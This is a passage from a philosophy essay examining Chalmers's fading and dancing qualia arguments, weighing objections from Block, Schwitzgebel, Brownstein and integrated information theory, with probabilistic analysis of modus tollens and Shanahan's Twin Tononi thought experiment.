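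It is hard to find a reason to accept the premise for systems like Joe. If Robot feels nothing, his organization is enough to produce the judgment "I see bright red" without any experience of red. Joe has the same organization, so he would make that judgment whatever he experienced. If he were right, it wouldn't be because his judgment had responded to his experience. Chalmers needs a law of nature that makes judgments match experience in every conscious system, and the ordinary accuracy of human beings is weak evidence for such a broad law.

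Schwitzgebel thinks that many kinds of creature with sophisticated behaviour probably exist in the universe, and that if only a few were made of the right stuff to feel, we would have to be suspiciously lucky to be among them. So he isn't defending the view that only neurons can feel, but his argument against it doesn't rely on what Joe would say about himself.

### Is something wrong with Joe?

Block raised a similar objection in his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, suggesting that Joe's introspective error is itself a malfunction. Schwitzgebel quotes him as calling Joe's condition "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable".

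Chalmers answers that Joe has the same organization as Dave. According to Mogensen, Block objects that defining malfunction by organization begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether organization settles everything that matters about a mind.

Block's definition also has a drawback. If getting one's experience badly wrong is enough to count as malfunctioning, the accuracy premise can't be false, for the reason given earlier. Chalmers could fairly complain that Block has made the premise trivial instead of refuting it.

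The argument doesn't have to depend on the word "malfunctioning". Suppose a machine checks banknotes for a magnetic strip, and it accepts forged notes that have a perfect strip. One engineer says that it has malfunctioned, because its job is to reject forgeries. Another says that it is working normally, because it detects the strip. They agree that its good record with ordinary notes is no reason to trust it with these. Similarly, if Joe is malfunctioning, the accuracy premise doesn't apply to him. If he isn't, he is still in circumstances that no human being has ever been in, and our good record in ordinary circumstances may not extend to them. Block himself says that familiar cases provide no precedent for unreliability on Joe's scale.

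Chalmers can still say that a forger is easier to believe in than a world where chips counterfeit experience. Forged notes exist, and we know how people make them, but nobody has shown that a chip could do everything a visual area does and yet leave out the experience. This is a reason to think Joe is improbable, but it applies equally to Robot and doesn't come from any special absurdity in Joe's mistake.

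### Experience without access

Some scientific theories separate experience from introspection even in healthy brains. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that visual experience arises from local activity at the back of the brain, when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information never reaches the areas that control speech and judgment. As Mogensen points out, such activity needn't be available for introspective report. A healthy person could then have an experience that he can't describe.

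Rival theories make this less likely. On the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, memory and speech, so people can normally report their experiences. The accuracy premise fits this theory well, and much better than it fits Lamme's. In another post from 2025, Schwitzgebel warns that researchers who rely on introspection risk presupposing that theories like Lamme's are false. Starting an argument from the accuracy premise carries the same risk.

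An experiment George Sperling published in 1960 shows why the theories are hard to separate. He flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only four or five. When he played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know in advance which row he would choose, so they must have briefly retained information about most of the letters.

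One interpretation is that the participants experienced nearly all the letters in detail but forgot most of them before they could report them. Another is that most of the information was unconscious, and the tone made them conscious of one row. Both interpretations fit the scores.

The same disagreement arises over everyday life. Some people say that they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual scene, background noise and the pressure of their shoes. Others say that they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. In 2010, Schwitzgebel argued that the two groups mean the same thing by "experience" and probably don't differ much in what they experience, so at least one group must be radically wrong. He suggested that the mistake could arise because asking yourself whether you can feel your feet may produce the feeling, and you then conclude that it was there all along.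 Someone might likewise conclude that a refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever he opens the door.

If he is right, many sane and reflective people are wrong about how much they are experiencing right now. That is a serious problem for any general claim that rational people can't be badly mistaken about their experience. But these people are mainly wrong about what lies outside their attention, and they do experience what they attend to. Schwitzgebel grants, in the second of those 2025 posts, that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of one's visual field. Joe is wrong about almost exactly these things at the basketball game.

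Lamme's theory has a similar limit as a reply to Chalmers. It allows for experiences that people fail to report, but when Joe looks closely at colours, he reports vivid experiences of them that he doesn't have. The theory's main contribution is to place experience in one part of the brain and judgment about it in another. Anyone who accepts that, and also thinks that the visual areas have to be made of neurons, has to accept that chips in those areas could leave a person with false beliefs about his own visual experience.

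### Errors that nobody could correct

Real mistakes about experience differ from Joe's in another way. People can usually discover them, or could in better circumstances.

| Case | Rational and attentive? | Could the person find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer misses a change in a photograph | Rational, but attending to something else | Yes, once somebody points it out |
| A patient with Anton syndrome says he can see | Attentive, but not reasoning normally | Perhaps, if he recovers |
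| Someone misjudges how much he experiences outside attention | Yes | Uncertain, because checking may change the experience |
| Joe takes faint pink for bright red | Yes, by the standard of his organization | No |
| Dave misses the change from red to blue | Yes, by the standard of his organization | No |

Defenders of Chalmers can say the real absurdity is that Joe will reach the same wrong answer however carefully he attends to his experience and however many questions his friends ask. Ordinary mistakes, even many of them, don't amount to a mistake of this kind.

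This is the best defence of the premises, and it shows that change blindness is not a direct counterexample. It is less effective against Schwitzgebel's main objection. If scientists kept a person's brain in a vat, and a computer sent it all the signals it would have received from a normal body, he could never discover the truth about his surroundings, however attentive he was. We don't conclude that his situation is impossible, or that he would be irrational to trust his senses. Schwitzgebel thinks Dave is in the same position with respect to his own experience, because the thought experiment gives Dave identical signals throughout.

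Many people will feel that the comparison misses a difference. A tree can look different from how it is, but it is hard to see how a headache could feel different to someone from how it really feels. If the nature of experience rules this out, Joe's case is impossible in a much stronger sense than Chalmers claims. If it is only a regularity that this doesn't happen, the evidence for that regularity comes from people whose brains send different signals when their experience changes.

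*On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein 2025) supports the noticing premise with a different thought experiment. Surgeons replace the part of a patient's brain responsible for colour perception with a computer circuit that produces no experience of colour. Someone then shows the patient a red object and a green one and asks which is green. The circuit still processes the information, so the patient has a sense of the right answer, but he doesn't experience green. Brownstein thinks the patient would notice the difference, because we can tell whether we are choosing based on a conscious experience or a gut feeling. On this view, the patient would find that he had only a gut feeling and would behave differently as a result.

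Blindsight fits this description fairly well, since people with blindsight say they are guessing. But their brains don't have the functional organization of a sighted person's, and Brownstein's argument needs a patient whose circuit does everything the living tissue did. If the patient says "I'm only guessing", the circuit isn't doing everything the tissue did. Brownstein accepts that functioning would change, and he takes this as evidence that qualia have physical effects. He suggests that they influence which possible outcome of a quantum process occurs, which would require changing one of the standard rules of quantum mechanics. He cites no experimental observation of such an influence.

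Brownstein's position is therefore awkward for Chalmers to borrow. Brownstein accepts that a rational person would notice losing his colour experience, but denies that judgments about experience depend only on functional organization. He also concludes that ordinary computer circuits may never be conscious. If he is right about noticing, a patient with a silicon colour area would tell doctors that the colours had gone, so Joe, who goes on praising the uniforms, could not exist.

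## Does the absurdity force the retraction?

Brownstein and Chalmers both reject the idea that a patient could lose his colour experience to a silicon circuit without noticing. Chalmers concludes that the experience would survive the replacement, and Brownstein concludes that the patient's brain would not keep working exactly as before. Both inferences are valid, because an absurd consequence shows only that at least one premise is false.

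### Duhem's point

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments. Léon Foucault had found in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although Newton's theory that light consists of particles predicted the opposite. Duhem observed that the prediction also needed assumptions about how matter acts on the particles. The experiment therefore counted against the whole group of assumptions, not against the claim that light consists of particles alone. He contrasted this with Euclid's proofs by reductio, where the only alternative to a claim is its denial. In physics, he thought, logic doesn't determine which assumption to drop, so physicists have to rely on good sense.

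The premises of the fading argument are a group of this kind. Chalmers gives up the claim that Robot feels nothing. Godfrey-Smith and Cao doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen denies that anyone in the middle of the series has faint experience, and Schwitzgebel thinks Joe could well be wrong about his own experience.

An opponent can also reverse the argument. She says that absent qualia are possible, that if they are, fading qualia are possible too, and therefore that fading qualia are possible. Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects many disputes with this structure. The classic case is G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any premise in a sceptic's argument against the external world. Someone equally sure that water pipes feel nothing will accept whatever follows from that, including the possibility of fading qualia.

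Chalmers can answer that intuition is a poor guide to what is empirically possible, as he did when people found it odd that the population of China might be conscious. But then he can't reject Joe's case just because it seems strange. He has to rely on the regularity that rational people judge their experience accurately.

Gwern quotes two derivations by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that illustrate the choice. Suppose that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a fraction as a solution. Then x² = 2 has a solution p/q, so p² = 2q². But 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so some whole number is both even and odd. Now suppose that every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Then x² = −1 has a solution that is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians rejected the first supposition but kept the second and called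 the new number *i*.

The form of the two derivations doesn't explain this. A whole number that is both even and odd would make arithmetic inconsistent, whereas *i* broke only the rule that squares are never negative, which held for all the more familiar numbers. The accuracy premise looks more like that rule, since Chalmers offers it as a regularity in familiar cases and grants that Joe's case may involve no contradiction. But mathematicians had a good reason to accept *i*, because it turned out to be extremely useful, and Chalmers's opponent needs a comparable reason to accept Joe's case.

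### The conflict in numbers

Let H be the claim that absent or inverted qualia are possible, let O be the claim that the odd case is possible, and let P measure how confident someone is in a claim. Nobody can be more confident that H and O are both true than that O is true. So P(O) is at least P(H) × P(O given H), and therefore:

P(H) ≤ P(O) / P(O given H)

Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that O would be possible if H were, and gives O itself a 5 per cent chance. Her confidence in H can be at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Carl Wagner derived the best possible bounds of this kind in "Modus Tollens Probabilized" (2004). According to its abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Modus Tollendo Tollens'*, the probability that H is false approaches 1 as P(O given H) and the probability that O is false both approach 1.

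The same inequality works in the other direction. Someone who starts with P(H) at 0.5 and accepts the derivation must put P(O) at 0.475 or more. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) gives the full range, which here is 0.475 to 0.975. The upper limit is high because the calculation doesn't restrict how probable O is if H is false. In general, as *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) notes, modus tollens under uncertainty doesn't give a single probability.

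P(O given H) measures the strength of Chalmers's derivation better than the probability that either H is false or O is true. Jahn and Scheutz prove in *Investigating a Generalization of Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals* that the second probability is never lower than the first, and it can be much higher. A person who gives H a 5 per cent chance must be at least 95 per cent sure that either H is false or O is true, even if he has never heard of the switch. Objections to the derivation lower P(O given H). If Mogensen persuaded someone to put it at 0.5, and that person gave O a 5 per cent chance, he could give H a chance of up to 10 per cent. If he put it at 0.1, he could give H up to 50 per cent.

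So nobody can consistently assign probabilities of 0.5 to H, 0.05 to O and 0.95 to O given H, but the derivation doesn't determine which of the three to change.

One way to choose new probabilities is to treat the derivation as a discovery. Suppose someone first assigns probabilities to H and O as if they were independent, and then becomes certain that H implies O. She rules out H without O and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

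| H before | O before | H after | O after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The person in the top row gives up H, as Chalmers recommends. The person in the bottom row was more confident that H is true than that the odd case (O) is impossible, so she comes to believe in O. Both used the same derivation and the same rule, and both started with the same low confidence in O.

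### Is there a separate reason to reject the odd case?

The table treats H and O as independent, but they aren't. Joe's experience differs from Dave's although the two are functional isomorphs, so his case violates organizational invariance. If H is read broadly, as the claim that isomorphs can differ in experience at all, then O can be true only if H is. So P(O) equals P(H) × P(O given H). If the derivation is reliable, P(O given H) is close to 1, so P(O) is close to P(H). Someone who puts O at 5 per cent has in effect already put H at about 5 per cent.

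This is the basis for a charge that the whole argument is circular, because no one can judge O improbable without first judging H improbable. The charge is broader than Block's complaint, which was about a single premise, the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. The evidence that people describe their experience accurately doesn't answer it, because that evidence comes only from people with ordinary brains, whom both sides expect to be accurate.

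The premises of any valid argument rule out the denial of its conclusion, so ruling it out isn't enough to make an argument circular. Circularity depends on whether a person could have a reason for the premises without already accepting the conclusion. Someone who has never thought about silicon might find it plausible that a sane, attentive person can't be massively wrong about what he is feeling, and have no firm opinion about whether robots could be conscious. Chalmers shows her that these attitudes conflict, and if she is surer of the first, she has a reason to think that a silicon isomorph would be conscious.

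The argument has much less force for someone who already had Joe in mind when he formed his view of robots. He never held the accuracy premise for partly silicon brains, so he has no inconsistency to repair. Chalmers can still appeal to the simplicity of a single rule for all conscious beings. But organizational invariance is also such a rule, so one could argue for it on the same grounds without mentioning Joe or the switch.

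### What a report of "no change" is worth

An experiment might seem a better way to decide. Chalmers thinks that if surgeons installed the switch in him, his report of seeing a constant red would be hard to dispute as evidence, and he would become even more convinced of his view.

How strongly a report supports one hypothesis over another depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the report on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a lamp changed from red to blue, and a man who was watching it says that it didn't. If he would say this 99 per cent of the time when the lamp stays red and 1 per cent of the time when it turns blue, the ratio is 99 to 1, and the chance that the lamp changed falls to about 0.25 per cent.

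In the switching experiment, by contrast, Chalmers will say "no change" whether or not his qualia dance, because the experiment is designed that way. The report has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. An observer who assigned a 20 per cent probability to dancing qualia before the report should still assign 20 per cent after it, and after a hundred further reports.

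The experiment could still test other premises. If Chalmers said that the apple had turned blue, either the two circuits would not be isomorphic or judgment would depend on more than organization. Brownstein expects something like this outcome, so a report of "no change" would count against him, though not against someone who believes in silent dancing.

Physicists were eventually able to test Albert Einstein's most famous objection to quantum mechanics. In 1935 he and two colleagues argued that if the theory were complete, a measurement on one particle would affect another far away, which he found unacceptable. Later physicists discovered that quantum mechanics and its more intuitive rivals predicted different results for certain pairs of measurements, and the experimental results matched the predictions of quantum mechanics. Collecting people's reports can't settle whether dancing qualia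 are possible, because those who believe in them and those who don't predict the same reports.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that Chalmers's evidence includes the experience itself as well as what he says about it. If his experience stays red, he is aware of a steady red, and a man whose qualia are dancing is not. The two men say the same thing but have different evidence, much as someone who sees a real lake has evidence that someone looking at a perfect mirage lacks.

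This reply has some force for the person with the switch, provided that experience can justify a belief even when the person couldn't tell if the experience were absent. It gives other people no reason to share his belief, because Chalmers would announce his growing conviction in either case. It also can't help him much if he is wondering which case he is in, because in both he would go through the same reasoning and conclude that his experience had been steady.

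Chalmers could use the reply without any surgery to argue that his own qualia aren't dancing as the molecules in his neurons change. But most of his opponents agree with that. They disagree with him about what would happen with a chip, and nobody has experienced that.

### A difference inside one subject

Anyone who thinks absent or inverted qualia are possible already accepts that two systems could behave alike but differ in experience. Chalmers's odd cases involve the same mismatch within one conscious subject, whose experience changes while their behavior stays the same.

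Some people find even the original hypothesis absurd. A commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's (2014) blog post *Integrated Information Theory* finds it bizarre, even without a switch, that only one of two behaviourally indistinguishable systems could have qualia. Anyone who shares this reaction doesn't need Chalmers's argument. Others might ask why the same mismatch between behaviour and experience becomes intolerable when it happens to a single person.

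One answer is that in Locke's example neither man can compare the two colours. Each sees only his own violet, and nobody faults his powers of observation for not knowing how it looks to his neighbour. Dave has both experiences within a few seconds, while thinking about the colour of the apple. Unlike Locke's example, his failure to notice the change therefore conflicts with a belief about what people can know of themselves. Many philosophers have accepted inversion between people without supposing that someone could overlook it in himself, so the thought experiment does more than repeat their original commitment.

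But how astonishing Dave's failure to notice the switch is depends on how he ordinarily notices a change. If attention gives him direct contact with his experience, his failure is astonishing, because the switch doesn't affect that contact. If he relies on a change in the signals in his brain, as in Schwitzgebel's model, then after the switch he has almost as little access to the colour he saw a moment earlier as one of Locke's men has to the colour the other sees. On the signal view, the derivation illustrates H in a surprising way but gives little reason to reject it.

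### A theory that accepts the consequence

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives Chalmers's opponent a reason for H that doesn't depend on the oddness of crowds and water pipes. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, starts from axioms about the essential properties of experience and infers what a physical system must be like to have experience. For example, every experience is a unified whole, so the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so as to make the system a unified whole too. Only causes and effects inside the system count. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain that the relation between the system's inputs and outputs is irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* sums this up as a requirement for physical, not merely functional, integration.

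A simplified example shows what the theory measures. Two components, A and B, are each on or off, and at every tick each copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, A must have been off and B on, so the pair's present state carries two bits of information about its past. If we cut the connection and treat any input from outside each part as noise, A's state carries no information about A's own past, and the same is true of B, so the cut destroys both bits. In another device, A and B each copy their own previous state. This pair also carries two bits, but the cut destroys neither because each part keeps one bit by itself.

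Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is roughly the information a system loses under the cut that does the least damage. Current versions of IIT use more complicated measures, but feedback remains essential. The two-relay lamp device has a Φ of zero because A affects B but B never affects A. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* explains that Tononi and Koch describe a simple system with feedback and a functional equivalent without it, which needs more components and has a Φ of zero.

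IIT allows some silicon systems to be conscious. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports Tononi and Koch's view that an electronic device with connections and dynamics similar to a brain's would be conscious, but an emulation of the same brain on a conventional computer would not. A conventional computer's processor fetches instructions and data from memory, and each transistor depends directly on only a few others. Such a machine would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran.

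Chalmers's original Robot, with one chip for each neuron and the same connections between them, might therefore keep much of Dave's experience even if IIT is true. Shanahan changes the procedure to get a series in which experience disappears. Tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, and Φ gradually falls to almost zero.

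The person at the end of this series isn't obviously a functional isomorph. Chalmers would probably say that he is, since he allows that one homunculus with a vast set of written records could preserve a brain's organization. A supporter of IIT can answer that the records don't affect one another, because the processor makes all the changes. If she is right, the computer lacks the original causal organization, so its lack of experience isn't a counterexample to Chalmers's principle. The systems without feedback aren't counterexamples either, since they share only the inputs and outputs of the originals. The conflict between IIT and organizational invariance is therefore narrower than it first appears, and depends on what counts as one component affecting another.

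*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a defence of functionalism, argues that if some physical structure matters to consciousness, it belongs in the description of what a successful copy has to reproduce. Critics must therefore specify the structure instead of just objecting that a simulation is only a simulation. This is a fair demand on someone who says only that life or biology matters, but integrated information theory (IIT) already meets it with a mathematical definition. If the description included the structure IIT defines, a successful copy would need different hardware, because no program can give a conventional computer feedback that its circuits lack.

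### Twin Tononi

Shanahan's patient is Tononi himself, who doesn't know about the procedure. When it is over, Twin Tononi (TT) still defends IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious. Scientists then show him a scan of his head in which all the neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, decide that he isn't conscious, or decide that he was wrong about functionalism. The scan is accurate, and Tononi and Koch regard their own consciousness as the one thing they are absolutely certain of, so Shanahan expects TT to give up his objection to functionalism. The original Tononi would have to reply that TT is a zombie, however passionately TT protests.

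In an extension of the thought experiment, scientists torture TT, then adjust the real neurons to match what has happened since and switch them back on. If IIT is true, nobody felt the torture, but Tononi now remembers it vividly and complains. The scientists offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory before they restore his neurons. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would accept.

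Refusing doesn't require much doubt, though. Suppose someone would undergo real torture for no less than ten million dollars (a made-up figure). For them, 10,000 dollars is a bad bargain if the chance that TT feels the torture is more than one in a thousand. Tononi could therefore be 99 per cent sure of his theory and still turn the money down.

Cerullo argues that IIT is open to the fading and dancing arguments because it isn't a form of computational functionalism. This charge alone doesn't persuade Tononi, who can accept the consequence and keep the theory, as he has done with other odd consequences. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson describes Tononi's response to his objection that, under IIT, a simple but large enough circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would be vastly more conscious than a human being. Aaronson regarded this as a refutation, but Tononi accepted in a fourteen-page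 reply that a large, simple grid could be conscious.

Cerullo's other criticisms matter more here, because they concern how confident anyone should be in IIT to begin with. He says that Tononi doesn't justify the principle behind IIT's main theoretical argument, and he constructs a deliberately trivial rival theory that he says explains the evidence just as well. If he is right, a supporter of IIT shouldn't start in the bottom row of the table, at 99 per cent. If she started at 50 per cent, the odd case would be enough to make her give up the theory.

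It is also hard to see how reports could restore her confidence. For any limited period, an engineer can replace a network that has feedback with a larger one that has none but gives the same answers, using a separate layer of components for each time step. Φ drops to zero and the reports stay the same. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends this objection to theories that aren't about feedback, including functionalist ones. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes when one system replaces another with the same reports, the prediction no longer matches the reports. If the prediction never changes under such replacements, it depends on the reports alone and the theory is trivial. A functionalist who wants to say *which* organizations produce experience therefore faces the problem too, since differently organized systems can give the same answers.

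Moon and Pae also worry that if a creature without consciousness could do everything we do, it is unclear what evolutionary advantage consciousness gave our ancestors. Tononi and Koch's example suggests a possible answer, because the system without feedback needed more components than the one with feedback. Natural selection might therefore favour compact brains with a lot of feedback, which would also be conscious.

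Shanahan's strongest objection is about self-knowledge. People don't calculate their Φ before saying they are conscious, and a brain's high Φ plays no causal role in those statements. Tononi and TT make the same claims through matching causal processes, so it is hard to see why Tononi's claims should count as knowledge and TT's as a mistake. Organizational invariance avoids this difficulty because the organization that produces a person's judgments about their experience also determines the experience.

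This is a more serious problem for IIT than the strangeness of Joe's case, since the theory's axioms come from reflection on experience. TT could write down the same axioms and derive the same theory while feeling nothing. If judgments about experience can be that independent of experience, they are a doubtful starting point for a science of it. Accepting the odd case does less to undermine the view of someone who ties consciousness to living cells because of what biologists have learned about brains, though he too has to trust people's reports about when they are conscious.

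Tononi can answer that he knows he is conscious from the experience itself, not from whatever caused him to say so, and that TT has no such experience to rely on. A defender of Chalmers gives the same answer when he says that the man with the switch has better evidence than his own words. If this answer is good for the man with the switch, Tononi can use it too. Otherwise, a report of "no change" gives even the man who makes it no evidence that his experience stayed the same.
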